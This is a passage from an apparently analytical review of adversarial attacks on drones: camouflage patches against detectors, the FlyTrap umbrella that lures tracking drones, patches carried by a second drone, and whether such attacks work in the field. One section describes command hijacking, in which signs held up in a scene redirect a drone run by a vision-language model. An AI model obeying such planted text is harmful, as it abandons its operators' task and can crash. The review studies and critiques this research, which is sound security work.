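Van Etten then tried to design patches that were harder to notice. He made 24 of them for cars, vans, trucks and buses in VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, and varied their size, colour and transparency. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38. But a patch detector trained on ten of them had an average F1 score of 0.68 across all 24. That is 24% higher than the vehicle detector's score without patches, which is probably why he wrote that the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the objects they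 were meant to hide.

The most effective patches were large and opaque, which also made them the easiest to find. Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. They reduced the vehicle detector's score to 0.25 and 0.38, while the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten suspects the patch detector missed them because they looked very different from the ten training patches. If so, a defender would need a large and varied collection of patterns, and an attacker could respond with a new style.

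The objection also has limits. Van Etten added all the patches digitally, and many were partly transparent, unlike a printed sheet. He tested the patch detector on images that contained patches, so the results do not measure how many false alarms it would raise over a city full of signs, awnings and tarpaulins. Even with a working patch detector, the defender would learn only that somebody has something to hide, though that may be enough reason to send a drone back for a closer look.

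One response is to make the patch look like its surroundings. In *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, Kong, Liang and Ren (2024) used an image generator guided by words such as "desert, sand, camouflage". The words restricted the patch's colours, while optimisation changed its texture to fool the detector. On the colour scale used in the printer test, a sand-coloured patch differed from its surroundings by 6.6, compared with 56 for a well-known earlier pattern.

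In digital tests by Kong and colleagues, the matching patches were almost as effective as the conspicuous ones. The sand-coloured patch reduced the scores of four versions of YOLOv5 to between 5% and 21% of normal, and the earlier, conspicuous pattern reduced them to between 4% and 20%. But a random patch also reduced them to between 11% and 26%. The patches covered 30% of each vehicle, and this alone may have caused most of the drop.

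Kong and colleagues also photographed a model car with a patch 2 centimetres wide. On grass, their patch lowered the score to 27.4, slightly further than an earlier conspicuous pattern, which lowered it to 30.8. They used a map of the image regions that influence a standard image classifier to estimate how much attention a patch would attract, and did not ask people.

This answers only part of Van Etten's objection. A person looking at the picture might well overlook a sand-coloured patch on sand, but a model trained to find patches could learn to recognise the texture instead of the colour. Kong and colleagues do not test their patches against such a model or cite Van Etten. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that coarse, printable decals may be harder for some automatic defences to locate, because many of these look for fine detail, but they have not tested this hypothesis.

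### Patterns and thermal materials on drones

None of the experiments above filmed a patterned drone from the ground, so there is little evidence on whether a printed pattern would hide a drone from cameras there. Results from patterns on car roofs are a poor guide, mainly because a small drone has much less surface to print on.

The decal that hid 69% of vehicles at heights of 19 to 30 metres was about 47 to 75 pixels wide in those images. Above 50 metres, where it hid 3.6%, it was less than 30 pixels wide. A flat panel 15 centimetres wide on a drone's underside would be 47 to 75 pixels wide only if each pixel covered 2 to 3 millimetres. A ground camera with a strong zoom lens might achieve this resolution once it has found the drone. But if it first searches a wide area at 10 centimetres per pixel, the panel is only one or two pixels wide during the search, too few to show a pattern.

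The viewing conditions also differ. A ground camera often sees the shaded underside of a drone against a bright sky, which makes printed colours hard to distinguish. The drone tilts as it accelerates, and its arms and propellers change its outline. Designers could simulate these conditions when searching for a pattern, as they do for cars and clothes, but the patterned drone would still have to be harder to detect than a plain one under the same conditions. The thermal detector that Lenhard and colleagues tested missed most of the smallest drones even without a pattern, so distance may help a pilot more than an optimised pattern.

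Hiding a drone from a thermal camera would require a different kind of pattern, since ordinary ink changes an object's colour far more than its apparent temperature. A designer would have to vary the temperature across the drone's surface or use materials that give off different amounts of heat radiation. Lenhard and colleagues' detector missed far more of the drones that were about as warm as their background, so a covering that matched the background's apparent temperature might help hide a drone. The covering would have to keep working as the motors warmed up and the background changed from buildings to sky.

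## Attacks on drones that follow or navigate by sight

When a drone steers by its own camera, an error in interpreting one image changes the drone's movement and therefore the next image. In this closed loop, an attack's success rate on separate images poorly predicts where the drone ends up.

### How a wrong box moves a drone

Drones that follow people usually steer by the output of a tracker, keeping the person's bounding box centred in the image and at its original size. According to Xie and colleagues, the most widely used controllers judge the person's distance only by the size of this box.

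An object of height $s$ at distance $d$ appears

$$p = \frac{f s}{d}$$

pixels tall, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000, a person 1.8 metres tall appears 150 pixels tall from 12 metres away. Suppose something makes the tracker draw a box only 75 pixels tall. The software treats the person as twice as far away and flies towards them. If the box goes on covering half the person's height, it reaches 150 pixels again at 6 metres, where the whole person would be 300 pixels tall. The drone stops there, at half its original distance.

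Xie and colleagues state a general version of this as a theorem. With an umbrella in front of the person, the drone should stop at

$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0$$

where $d_0$ is the starting distance, $\lambda$ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and $r$ is the "shrink rate", the size of the box relative to the umbrella. They define both ratios by area, but their proof applies them to lengths. The difference is large. If a box keeps its proportions and loses half its area, its height falls only to $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71%, of what it was. With an umbrella as large as the person, the drone then stops at about 8.5 metres, not 6. For areas, the formula should be

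$$d = d_0 \sqrt{\lambda\, r}$$

so the box has to shrink to a quarter of the area to halve the distance. The slip makes some of the paper's digital results look stronger than they are, because the team reads a halved area as a halved distance. It does not affect the physical tests, in which the team measured the distances directly.

The geometry also determines where the drone stops. If the tracker locks onto a figure 45 centimetres tall on the umbrella, the drone flies forward until the figure looks as tall as the person did from 12 metres, then hovers 3 metres away. To bring the drone within half a metre, the tracker would have to settle on a detail only 7.5 centimetres tall. From 12 metres, that detail is about 6 pixels tall in the example camera, too small to pass for a person. To bring the drone that close, the pattern therefore has to draw the tracker to smaller and smaller details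 as the drone approaches.

An error in a single frame achieves very little. A drone that flies at 5 metres a second and updates its course 20 times a second moves only 25 centimetres between updates. If the next box is right, the person looks slightly too large and the drone backs off again. The error therefore has to persist, which it tends to do because trackers search for the person only in an area around the last box. The size of that area depends on the size of the box, so the tracker searches less of the surroundings once the box has shrunk onto the umbrella. Xie and colleagues give this as one reason why a passer-by in a test video did not draw the tracker away from the umbrella.

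### The FlyTrap umbrella

The most thorough study of such an attack is FlyTrap, which a team at the University of California, Irvine, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. The attacker, whom the drone is following, opens an umbrella with a printed pattern, points it at the drone and waits for the drone to come closer. An umbrella is large, nearly flat and easy to aim upwards, and it can stay folded until needed.

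The team assumed that the attacker knows the tracker completely, perhaps after buying the same drone and reverse-engineering its software. The optimisation resembles the one for printed patches, with two additions. First, the software shows the tracker the umbrella at progressively shorter distances, so that the pattern keeps working as the drone approaches. Second, it rewards high confidence as well as a small box, because flight software ignores low-confidence boxes. An attack that merely confuses the tracker would make the drone stop following, and its operator could select the person again.

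Xie and colleagues filmed four people from the air in fields, car parks and similar places. They tested MixFormer, a recent tracker based on a transformer, and three versions of SiamRPN, an older and faster tracker, with different image networks (AlexNet, ResNet and MobileNet). A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box lay entirely on the umbrella, covered no more than a set share of it, and had at least a set confidence. The team averaged the success rate over limits from 0.1 to 0.9 for both the share and the confidence. This measure is strict, because a pattern that always produced a confident box just under half the umbrella's area would score only a little over 50%.

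For comparison, the team digitally placed an ordinary photograph of a person on the umbrella, at the size that worked best.

| Pattern on the umbrella | MixFormer | SiamRPN, AlexNet | SiamRPN, ResNet | SiamRPN, MobileNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a person | 46.3% | 37.2% | 24.9% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| Optimised without the approach | 42.0% | 17.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% | 33.9% |
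| Optimised with the approach | 78.7% | 35.6% | 50.8% | 49.1% | 53.6% |

Simulating the approach clearly helped. Patterns optimised without it did slightly worse on average than the photograph, which requires no knowledge of the tracker. On SiamRPN with AlexNet, the photograph beat both optimised patterns, although the paper states that FlyTrap consistently did better. The photograph might have done even better in a fairer test. The team counted 96 combinations, which implies that it tried each of 16 photographs on all six test videos, so most of the photographs would have shown a different person or place from the video.

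The optimised patterns worked much better than the photographs in situations that were not in the training videos. They averaged 61.8% against 27.3% in new places, 56.6% against 15.0% with new people, and 34.0% against 12.6% with new people in new places. The score was higher in new places than in familiar ones, so the test videos must have differed in difficulty, and gaps of a few points mean little.

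#### Transfer to other trackers

Patterns optimised with the approach hardly transferred to trackers other than the one they were built on. They scored 4.0% on average on those trackers, compared with 13.1% for patterns optimised without it. The best of the simpler patterns, built on MixFormer, averaged 18.2%.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the patterns' appearance. The simpler MixFormer pattern resembles a standing human, which any person tracker might match. The pattern optimised with the approach repeats smaller and smaller shapes, which keeps the box shrinking but depends more on the particular model. An attacker must therefore choose between a pattern that pulls a known drone very close and one that has some chance of working on an unknown drone.

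#### Checks on whether the tracker makes sense

Several defences look for tracking results that are implausible. Xie and colleagues tested three of them:

- PercepGuard judges from the shape and movement of the last ten boxes what kind of object they contain. In this test it raised an alarm if the answer was anything but a pedestrian.
- VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate object detector and checks whether the person's pose changes in a natural way. Its developers had not released one of its models, so the team trained a replacement.
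- VisionGuard predicts how the drone itself should move and raises an alarm if the actual movement differs.

The team then designed new patterns to evade PercepGuard and VOGUES. For PercepGuard, the search favoured boxes with human proportions. For VOGUES, the patterns also had to fool the object detector and the pose-estimation model. The table gives the alarm rates, averaged over the four trackers.

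| Defence | No umbrella | Ordinary umbrella | FlyTrap | FlyTrap designed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard failed almost completely against an attacker who had prepared for it, while VOGUES still raised an alarm in more than half of cases. Xie and colleagues count this as a success for the attack because an ordinary umbrella set off even more alarms, and a useful defence must not treat ordinary umbrellas as attacks. That is a fair criticism of VOGUES as a way to recognise attacks. However, a drone that stopped approaching during an alarm would still get some protection, although it would also stop for people carrying ordinary umbrellas. The results also varied between trackers. The evading pattern triggered alarms in 32.4% of cases on MixFormer but in 77.9% on SiamRPN with AlexNet, slightly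 more often than an ordinary umbrella.

FlyTrap evaded VisionGuard at every threshold, including those at which normal tracking set off the alarm. A tracker's box changes smoothly from frame to frame, so the drone moves smoothly towards the umbrella, and VisionGuard has no sudden movement to detect. But this result comes from one simulated attack flight of about 13 seconds, in which the drone and the person moved only along a straight line.

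Designing the patterns to evade defences made the attack little less effective. Patterns designed against PercepGuard averaged 57% on the main measure and those designed against VOGUES 48%, compared with 54% for patterns without these constraints. The team tested the evading patterns only on recorded video and in simulation, not in the flights with printed patterns.

### Tests with real drones

#### A drone carried by hand

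Xie and colleagues built a drone that ran each of the four trackers, and printed six umbrellas. In this test, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, for safety and to measure distances accurately. They stopped when the tracker's box was as large as it had been at the start. The team repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, with a person and a place that appeared in the training videos.

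The trials tested whether each of six umbrellas could bring the drone within three distances: 9 metres, which is close enough to use a net gun; 6 metres, the range of a known attack on a drone's cameras; and half a metre, which is within arm's reach. Every umbrella brought the drone within 9 metres in all seven trials. Five also brought it within 6 metres every time, and the sixth did so in six trials out of seven. Only the two umbrellas optimised with the approach brought it within half a metre, and both did so in all seven trials.

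The 9-metre result is weaker than it looks. If the starting distances were a metre apart, four of the seven already met the threshold before the attacker opened the umbrella, so an umbrella with no effect would have scored 57%. The half-metre result does not have this problem, and it fits the geometry well because the simpler patterns gave the tracker one fixed detail to lock onto, while the others gave it smaller details at closer range.

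The team carried the drone by hand, so it did not tilt to accelerate, overshoot, drift in the wind or lose track of the umbrella through its own movement, as it might in flight. Its obstacle avoidance, if it had any, played no part. The tracker's errors were consistent with a full approach, but the team did not test whether a flying drone with the same tracker would complete one.

#### Flights with commercial products

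The team flew three consumer drones ten times each, without having seen their software: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. An observer walked beside the flight path and estimated the drone's position from markers on the ground. The team used this position and the drone's altitude to calculate the distance.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
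|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

These are the most important results in the study, because the drones flew autonomously and the attacker had no knowledge of their trackers. In one flight, the screen of the Mini 4 Pro's remote control showed the tracking box shrinking onto a small part of the umbrella, which caused the drone to fly forwards at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5. In a demonstration, the team then caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun.

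The percentages are rough because each drone made only ten flights. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88% for six successes in ten flights and from 44% to 97% for eight. Even zero crashes in ten flights is compatible with a true crash rate of up to 26%.

Xie and colleagues counted a "crash" when the drone came within half a metre, close enough for a person to push the umbrella into it. They did observe high-speed collisions, but in their demonstration with the HoverAir the attacker hit the drone with the umbrella. The table does not establish that the smaller drones were more vulnerable, because they had only about 1.5 metres to cover, compared with 11.5 for the Mini 4 Pro. The team suspects that the two small drones lack checks on the state of the tracker that the Mini 4 Pro has, but could not confirm this without access to the software.

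Only one umbrella worked on the commercial drones: the simpler MixFormer pattern, which resembles a standing human. Xie and colleagues suggest that the others failed because they were built on SiamRPN, a convolutional network, and such patterns tend to transfer less well than those built on a transformer. An attacker who could not practise on the same type of drone would not have known which umbrella would work. The commercial flights were not meant to test the patterns optimised with the approach, so they do not show whether the design behind all the half-metre results in the hand-carried test would work on an unfamiliar drone.

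#### What the control tests rule out

To check whether an umbrella might confuse a tracker just by hiding most of a person, the team opened a plain black one in front of the same three drones. None of them reacted in ten repeated tests. The team also found that the pattern on one of the failed umbrellas was very similar in brightness to the pattern that worked. Therefore, neither hiding the person nor changing the brightness explains the result, and something else in the pattern must have attracted the tracker.

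But it is unclear whether the optimisation mattered, because the team reports no flight with an ordinary photograph of a person on the umbrella. In the digital test on MixFormer, such photographs scored 46.3% and the simpler optimised pattern scored 42.0%. The successful umbrella may have worked on the commercial drones only because it looked like a small, distant person, in which case a printed photograph might have worked too.

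This could make the weakness more serious, because an attacker would need no model, computing or reverse engineering. The weakness would also be harder to remove by retraining, since a tracker that has to recognise people at a distance will always treat small human figures as plausible targets. A few flights with a printed photograph would settle the question.

### Luring a drone as a form of protection

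Most of the attacks in the research literature help someone defeat a security system, but the umbrella could also help someone whom a drone is following without permission. Bell (2026) writes in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* that criminals could bring down a police or border drone, and people being stalked could bring down the drone that harasses them. Alfred Chen, one of the leaders of the research team, called the discovery "a double-edged sword" in an interview with Magill (2026) for *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*.

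The method works equally well against a police officer's drone and a stalker's because the tracker responds to the same pattern regardless of who selected the target. The defender needs no transmitter and does not have to find the pilot's radio link, so the method could work on a drone that flies without one. Capturing the drone, rather than making it lose its target, also lets investigators examine the flight records and perhaps identify the pilot.

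The umbrella affects only a drone that is following automatically. A pilot steering by hand and watching the video would see the umbrella and could fly around it. The person also has to notice the drone in time, point the umbrella at it and hold it there. In simulation, the pattern worked almost as well when it pointed up to 10 degrees away from the drone, but it lost much of its effect at 30 degrees. Bringing a drone closer is also risky, because its propellers can injure the person holding the umbrella and its camera gets a better view. In four of the ten flights with the Mini 4 Pro, the drone did not come within range of a net gun.

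The team also studied whether bystanders would find the umbrella suspicious, which matters more to a criminal than to a stalking victim. It showed 200 people in the United States a video of someone with an umbrella in a crowd on a dry day, then pictures of nine umbrellas. 58% did not notice the umbrella in the video. Only about one in twenty chose the FlyTrap design as the most suspicious of the nine, although it tied for third as the most eye-catching. Participants would presumably have answered differently if they had seen a drone diving towards the umbrella.

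Xie and colleagues reported the weakness to DJI and HoverAir before publishing it. If the manufacturers fix it, both police drones and stalkers' drones will be harder to lure, since many of them are the same products.

### Patches carried by another drone

*Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed mounting a printed patch on a second drone, which flies in front of the target drone's camera. A patch that can move around the target could, in principle, steer it in any direction, whereas an umbrella can only pull a drone towards the person holding it.

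Their target was PULP-Frontnet, a published network for the Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. The network takes a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels and estimates how far ahead of the drone a person is, how far to the side, how much higher or lower, and which way they are facing. The drone then moves to keep the person in the centre of the picture. If the network wrongly places the person a metre to the left, the drone moves left.

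The attacker chooses a false position $\bar{p}_k$ for the person and searches for the patch and the placement in the image that bring the network's answer closest to it:

$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{C \in S}\sum_{k} \left\lVert \bar{p}_k - f_\theta\big(\mathrm{place}(C, P, T_k)\big) \right\rVert$$

Here $S$ is a set of training images, $C$ is one of them, $P$ is the patch, $f_\theta$ is the network, and $T_k$ is the patch's position and size in the image when the attacker wants the network to output $\bar{p}_k$. The attacker uses the same patch for all the false positions and switches between them by moving the second drone, so that the patch appears larger, smaller or in another part of the image.

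Hanfeld and colleagues compared several ways to carry out this search on 4,028 images. They used two false positions, both one metre ahead of the drone, with one a metre to its left and the other a metre to its right. Optimising the patch and its placement together sometimes got stuck on a poor placement. Adding a second stage that tried 20 placements for each false position, most of them random, cut the remaining error by 42% but made the whole search take about 30 times as long. No drone flew in this test, so the figures are only a comparison of search methods and do not measure how far a drone would stray.

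A second study, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), added flights. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues put two patches on the attacking drone, one on each side, so it could switch between them by turning around. They estimate that a drone could carry up to four, on the sides of a box. They also added 2,116 images from their own laboratory to make the patches work in that room.

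With several patches, the search also has to decide which patch to use for which false position. It weights each patch's error so that the best one counts most. For patch $m$ with error $L_m$, the weight is

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-L_m}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

If one patch misses the chosen position by 0.2 metres and another by 2.2 metres, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The search then mostly improves the first patch for that position, so the second can be optimised for another position.

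During the attack, the software takes the target drone's position and the attacker's desired destination. For every combination of patch and placement, it calculates where the target would try to fly. It picks the combination that would bring the target closest to the destination, then sends the attacking drone to the spot where the target's camera will see the patch in that placement. It repeats the calculation as the target moves. Hanfeld and colleagues report that they used this method in real flights to lead a drone away from the person it was supposed to follow.

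The flights show that a closed loop can work in the attacker's favour, since the attacker can correct any error in the target's path by moving the patch. But conditions were favourable, because the attacker had the complete network and the patches suited the room. The attacker also has to know the target's position and orientation and stay in front of its camera while it moves. Against a larger drone outdoors, the attacking drone would have to track the target before it could exploit the target's own tracking.

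### Distance, guidance and obstacles

Many drones measure the distance to obstacles with two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the software calculates its distance from the shift:

$$Z = \frac{f b}{q}$$

where $b$ is the distance between the cameras and $q$ is the shift in pixels. With cameras 10 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a tree 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. If a misleading light or pattern makes the software match the wrong points and measure 20 pixels, it places the tree at 5 metres, and the drone may brake for no reason. If it measures 5 pixels, it places the tree at 20 metres, and the drone may fly into it. The same error matters far less at close range. An obstacle 2 metres away shifts by 50 pixels, so 10 pixels too many would move it only to about 1.7 metres.

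*DoubleStar*, published by Zhou and colleagues in 2022, uses a projector to attack this kind of obstacle avoidance, and FlyTrap's 6-metre threshold comes from that attack. Xie and colleagues argue that pulling a drone closer would bring it within the projector's range. They did not combine the two attacks, so the Mini 4 Pro coming within 6 metres in 30% of flights shows only how often the projector attack could have been tried. Such an attack is not necessarily adversarial in the strict sense, because software can match two images with a fixed procedure instead of a learned model.

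A drone can also estimate how far it has travelled by comparing successive images from one camera. Nemcovsky and colleagues severely distorted this estimate by placing patches at fixed positions in a simulated and a real environment, according to both 2023 papers by Hanfeld and colleagues. The attack accounted for whole sequences of images and different viewing angles, as an attack on a moving drone must. The errors accumulate because the drone calculates each new position from the last one. If it underestimates every metre by 10 centimetres, it will overshoot a target 90 metres away by 10 metres.

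Other networks turn a camera image directly into a steering command. One of them, DroNet, outputs a steering angle and the probability of a collision. Tian and colleagues attacked it by altering each image separately to push these outputs as far as possible from the correct values. Hanfeld and colleagues point out that this gives the attacker no control over where the drone goes, and that the change might even improve its flight. For example, a large error in the steering angle could take a drone around an obstacle it would otherwise have hit.

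In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which manoeuvres bring a drone to its goal. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained such a model to guide a simulated drone through obstacle courses, and the drone completed 97% of them. The completion rate fell to 35% when the researchers altered the model's input with the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. The study also proposes two models to detect such attacks.

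The completion rate is a better measure than accuracy on single images because it reflects whether the drone can recover from its errors. A drone can make several bad decisions safely in open space, then crash after a single one beside a wall. However, the basic iterative method normally calculates a new change for every input and needs the model's gradient. An attacker outside the drone would have to achieve a similar effect with objects, light or printed patterns, and the simulated result does not show that this is possible.

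### Written signs

Some experimental drones and robots take orders in ordinary language. They use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, so an operator can ask for "the getaway car" without training a detector for it. The model can also read text in the scene and may treat it as an order.

*CHAI* (2025), short for command hijacking against embodied AI, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in which a police officer sends a drone to find a suspect's car. Someone on the ground holds up a sign with different instructions. If the drone's AI model follows them, the drone might abandon the search, restart its software and fall to the ground.

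The paper also describes a sign that failed. The attacker held up the words "Go Onward" to DriveLM, a driving system running on the language model GPT-4o, while pedestrians were crossing the street. The model correctly decided to stop. Text in the image is only one of the things that affect the model's decision, and in this case the pedestrians counted for more. The researchers therefore set out to find which words, colours and positions make a sign effective.

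A handwritten sign meant to misdirect a drone is closer to a forged order than to a decoy, because it doesn't imitate an object. If the attacker tests many wordings and colours on a model and keeps the best, that search makes the sign an adversarial input, even though anyone can read it.

A written sign may transfer to unfamiliar models more easily than an optimised pattern, because every model that can follow written instructions has learned to read. The umbrella patterns that depended most on one tracker transferred worst, and a plain English sentence does not depend on any particular model. But text is subject to the same distance limits as patches. With the same example camera, a letter 20 centimetres tall is only about 4 pixels tall from 50 metres away, too small for any model to read reliably. From a follower drone 10 metres away, it would be about 20 pixels tall.

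## Whether laboratory attacks would work in the field

Optimised patterns, sounds and radio signals can fool particular models under particular conditions. Before an airport or an army has to plan for such an attack, four more things have to be true:

1. The attacker can shape what the sensor receives.
2. The attacker knows enough about the model, or can count on an attack built on another model to transfer.
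3. The effect survives changes in range, angle and weather, and lasts as long as the attacker needs it.
4. The attacker has no easier way to get the same result.

Few experiments test all four. A white-box attack on recorded images tests none of them, because it gives the attacker the data and the model, fixes the viewing conditions, and leaves out the alternatives.

Sceptics have challenged different parts of the argument, though none of those cited here claims that adversarial attacks are impossible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that research on defences had mostly considered "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial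 Intelligence* that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They found that such attacks are hard to design and carry out, and that cheaper methods often work better. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) used cases from internet security to argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers rely on simple tactics.

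### Getting a disturbance to the sensor

The best evidence that attackers can carry out such attacks in the field comes from attacks that already work outside a computer. A transmitted signal hid a drone from radio detectors across an office, and a printed umbrella drew in commercial drones.

Attackers also have more freedom than many experiments allow them. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to change. Under the strictest rule, the changed input must be indistinguishable from the original. Under looser rules, the attacker only has to preserve some content, as when a malware author must keep a program working. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would have to meet the strictest rule, and found no compelling example. A pilot who wants to hide a drone is in much the same position as the malware author, because the drone has to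 fly but can look as odd as the pilot likes, at least until a person sees it on camera.

The main objection to many published attacks is that they alter the data after the sensor has recorded it. Zhang and colleagues left such attacks out of their assessment because they require breaking into the military's network, and an intruder who had done that could cause more damage in other ways. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that, for someone with access, ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones. The National Academies, in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), call strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. The argument is convincing for attacks that alter recorded data, but cyber defence does not stop attacks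 that use a printed sheet or a transmitter outside the fence.

A physical attacker's disturbance may be lost before it reaches the target software. The RAND team tested a well-known attack on speech recognition that adds faint static to a recording. Listeners heard "we plan on retreating", while the software transcribed "continue forward". The attack worked every time when the software received the altered file directly, but it failed when the team played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio, because this added more noise.

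That failure is weaker evidence than it seems. The radio link added so much static that the software could not transcribe even unaltered recordings, so the attack was not tested against a working system. The attack had also not been optimised for a radio link, whereas the signal that hid a drone came from a search that allowed for unpredictable timing. The test shows that a digital attack may fail when played aloud, but not how well an attack designed for those conditions would work.

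### Knowing the model, or guessing well

Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less. They trained a simple network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it was right 73% of the time. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying how much the attacker knew. An attacker who lacked the model built a substitute, altered images to fool it, and relied on those images also fooling the original.

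| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the least informed attacker reduced the network to little better than guessing. When the team blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, the network's accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%. These results strongly support transfer, although the report is otherwise sceptical.

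The test favored the attacker, though, who could alter every pixel. The team also suggests that the photographs may be so alike that any substitute model ends up close to the real one. Results on drones are more mixed. The radio attack transferred partly between detectors trained on similar recordings, while the umbrella patterns that worked best on one tracker hardly affected the others.

Apruzzese and colleagues object that attackers usually can't see the model at all. They call a system invisible if the people it monitors get no clear response from it and so may not know whether, when or why it reacted. Their example is Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first checks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual activity. Only the last examines the content of a post. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques,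 and a blocked spammer generally cannot tell which layer was responsible. The workings of a counter-drone system are at least as hard to infer from outside. If guards come looking for the pilot, the alert could have come from the radar, the radio receiver, a camera or a neighbour's phone call.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. It says that real attackers have no access to the gradients of a model in use, and that outsiders are not supposed to be able to query the model. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of known cases, so it adds no new evidence on that point.

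#### Shared models and captured equipment

One reply is that models are less secret than this assumes. Some drones run freely available detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves cite Sun and colleagues, who found in 2021 that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all. Phone apps are a poor guide to military equipment but may be a fair one to cheap consumer drones, whose makers have similar reasons to save effort.

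An attacker can also buy or capture the equipment. An army that recovers a working enemy drone can show its camera one pattern after another and watch which way the drone tries to steer. This does not require extracting the model's parameters, so encrypting the model would not prevent it. Such an attack is plausible, but no public account appears to describe anyone using the perception model from a captured drone to design one. Counter-drone systems are harder to obtain because they usually stay under the defender's control, unless the manufacturer sells the same product widely.

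#### Patient testing

Attackers who can keep testing a detector may find ways to evade it, as happened in a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed. Technology companies challenged contestants to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same to a visitor but escaped seven detectors. The contestants could not see inside the detectors, but they could submit any page and receive a probability that it was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors within the 42 days allowed.

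The winning team used only 320 queries, but its two members took the full 42 days. The third-place contestant used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The fourth-place team made 9,982 queries, probably by automating the work. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of effort. The top teams whose methods are known relied on their expertise in web pages, not on gradients.

Even if the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is accurate, attackers could still find adversarial inputs by trial and error on a model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar argument in reply to the sceptics, suggesting that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best. This is an assumption about attackers, and the paper offers no observed case of it.

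The contestants received a score for every query, an advantage a drone pilot would not have. A pilot who tests patterns against an airport's system learns at most whether someone responded, and may lose a drone with each failure. Testing is therefore realistic mainly for someone who owns a copy of the target system.

### Keeping the effect as the view changes

The RAND team also tried to hide a real vehicle from a drone. It fixed printed patches to a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. A professional drone photographer filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) as it drove around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open high desert. The team had full knowledge of the three detectors, which shared one architecture but were trained on different sets of overhead images.

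The patches cut detection to almost nothing when added digitally to images from those collections. The printed patches were much less effective. They stopped the detectors from marking the Jeep correctly when the camera was about 100 feet (30 metres) up, but from higher up the camera could no longer resolve the patterns, and the detectors found the Jeep again.

Even the success at 30 metres was limited to a localisation error in the examples that Zhang and colleagues show. The detectors reported the Jeep as two separate objects, but an operator would still see boxes in the right place on the screen. The report also gives no detection rates for the physical trial. The detectors were not ideal for the test, since none had a class for Jeeps, two had not been trained on desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch. Hartnett and Zhang also led the 2022 evaluation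 of overhead patches described earlier, so the two publications should not count as independent confirmation.

The team concluded from this trial that an attacker would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields to hide something from a surveillance aircraft, which might be 250 kilometres away. A patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, which varies with the lens as well as the distance, so distance alone does not support this conclusion. If a car 4.5 metres long spans 45 pixels, a sheet 1.2 metres long on its roof spans 12. Both would span the same number of pixels from ten times as far away if the lens had ten times the focal length. A camera too far away to resolve the sheet may also have trouble recognising the car.

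The objection holds over a range of distances at which the detector still works but the attack no longer does. A detector can recognise a vehicle from its coarse shape, while most adversarial patterns work only when the camera captures finer detail. The Jeep entered that range at about 30 metres, and a simulated decal on vehicles lost most of its effect between 30 and 50 metres. The attacker does not control the camera's lens, height or angle, so cannot keep the target out of that range.

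Some physical results are more favourable to the attacker. A printed sheet on a car roof sharply lowered a detector's confidence from 40 metres away, and the umbrella drew a commercial drone closer from 12 metres away. These ranges could be enough against a drone that comes close to its target, but they are far short of the kilometre or more at which an airport needs to recognise an approaching drone.

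### Keeping the effect from frame to frame

Video gives a detector many chances. Suppose that an attack makes it miss a drone in 90% of frames, and that each miss is independent of the others. The probability that it reports the drone at least once in 30 frames, or one second of ordinary video, is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

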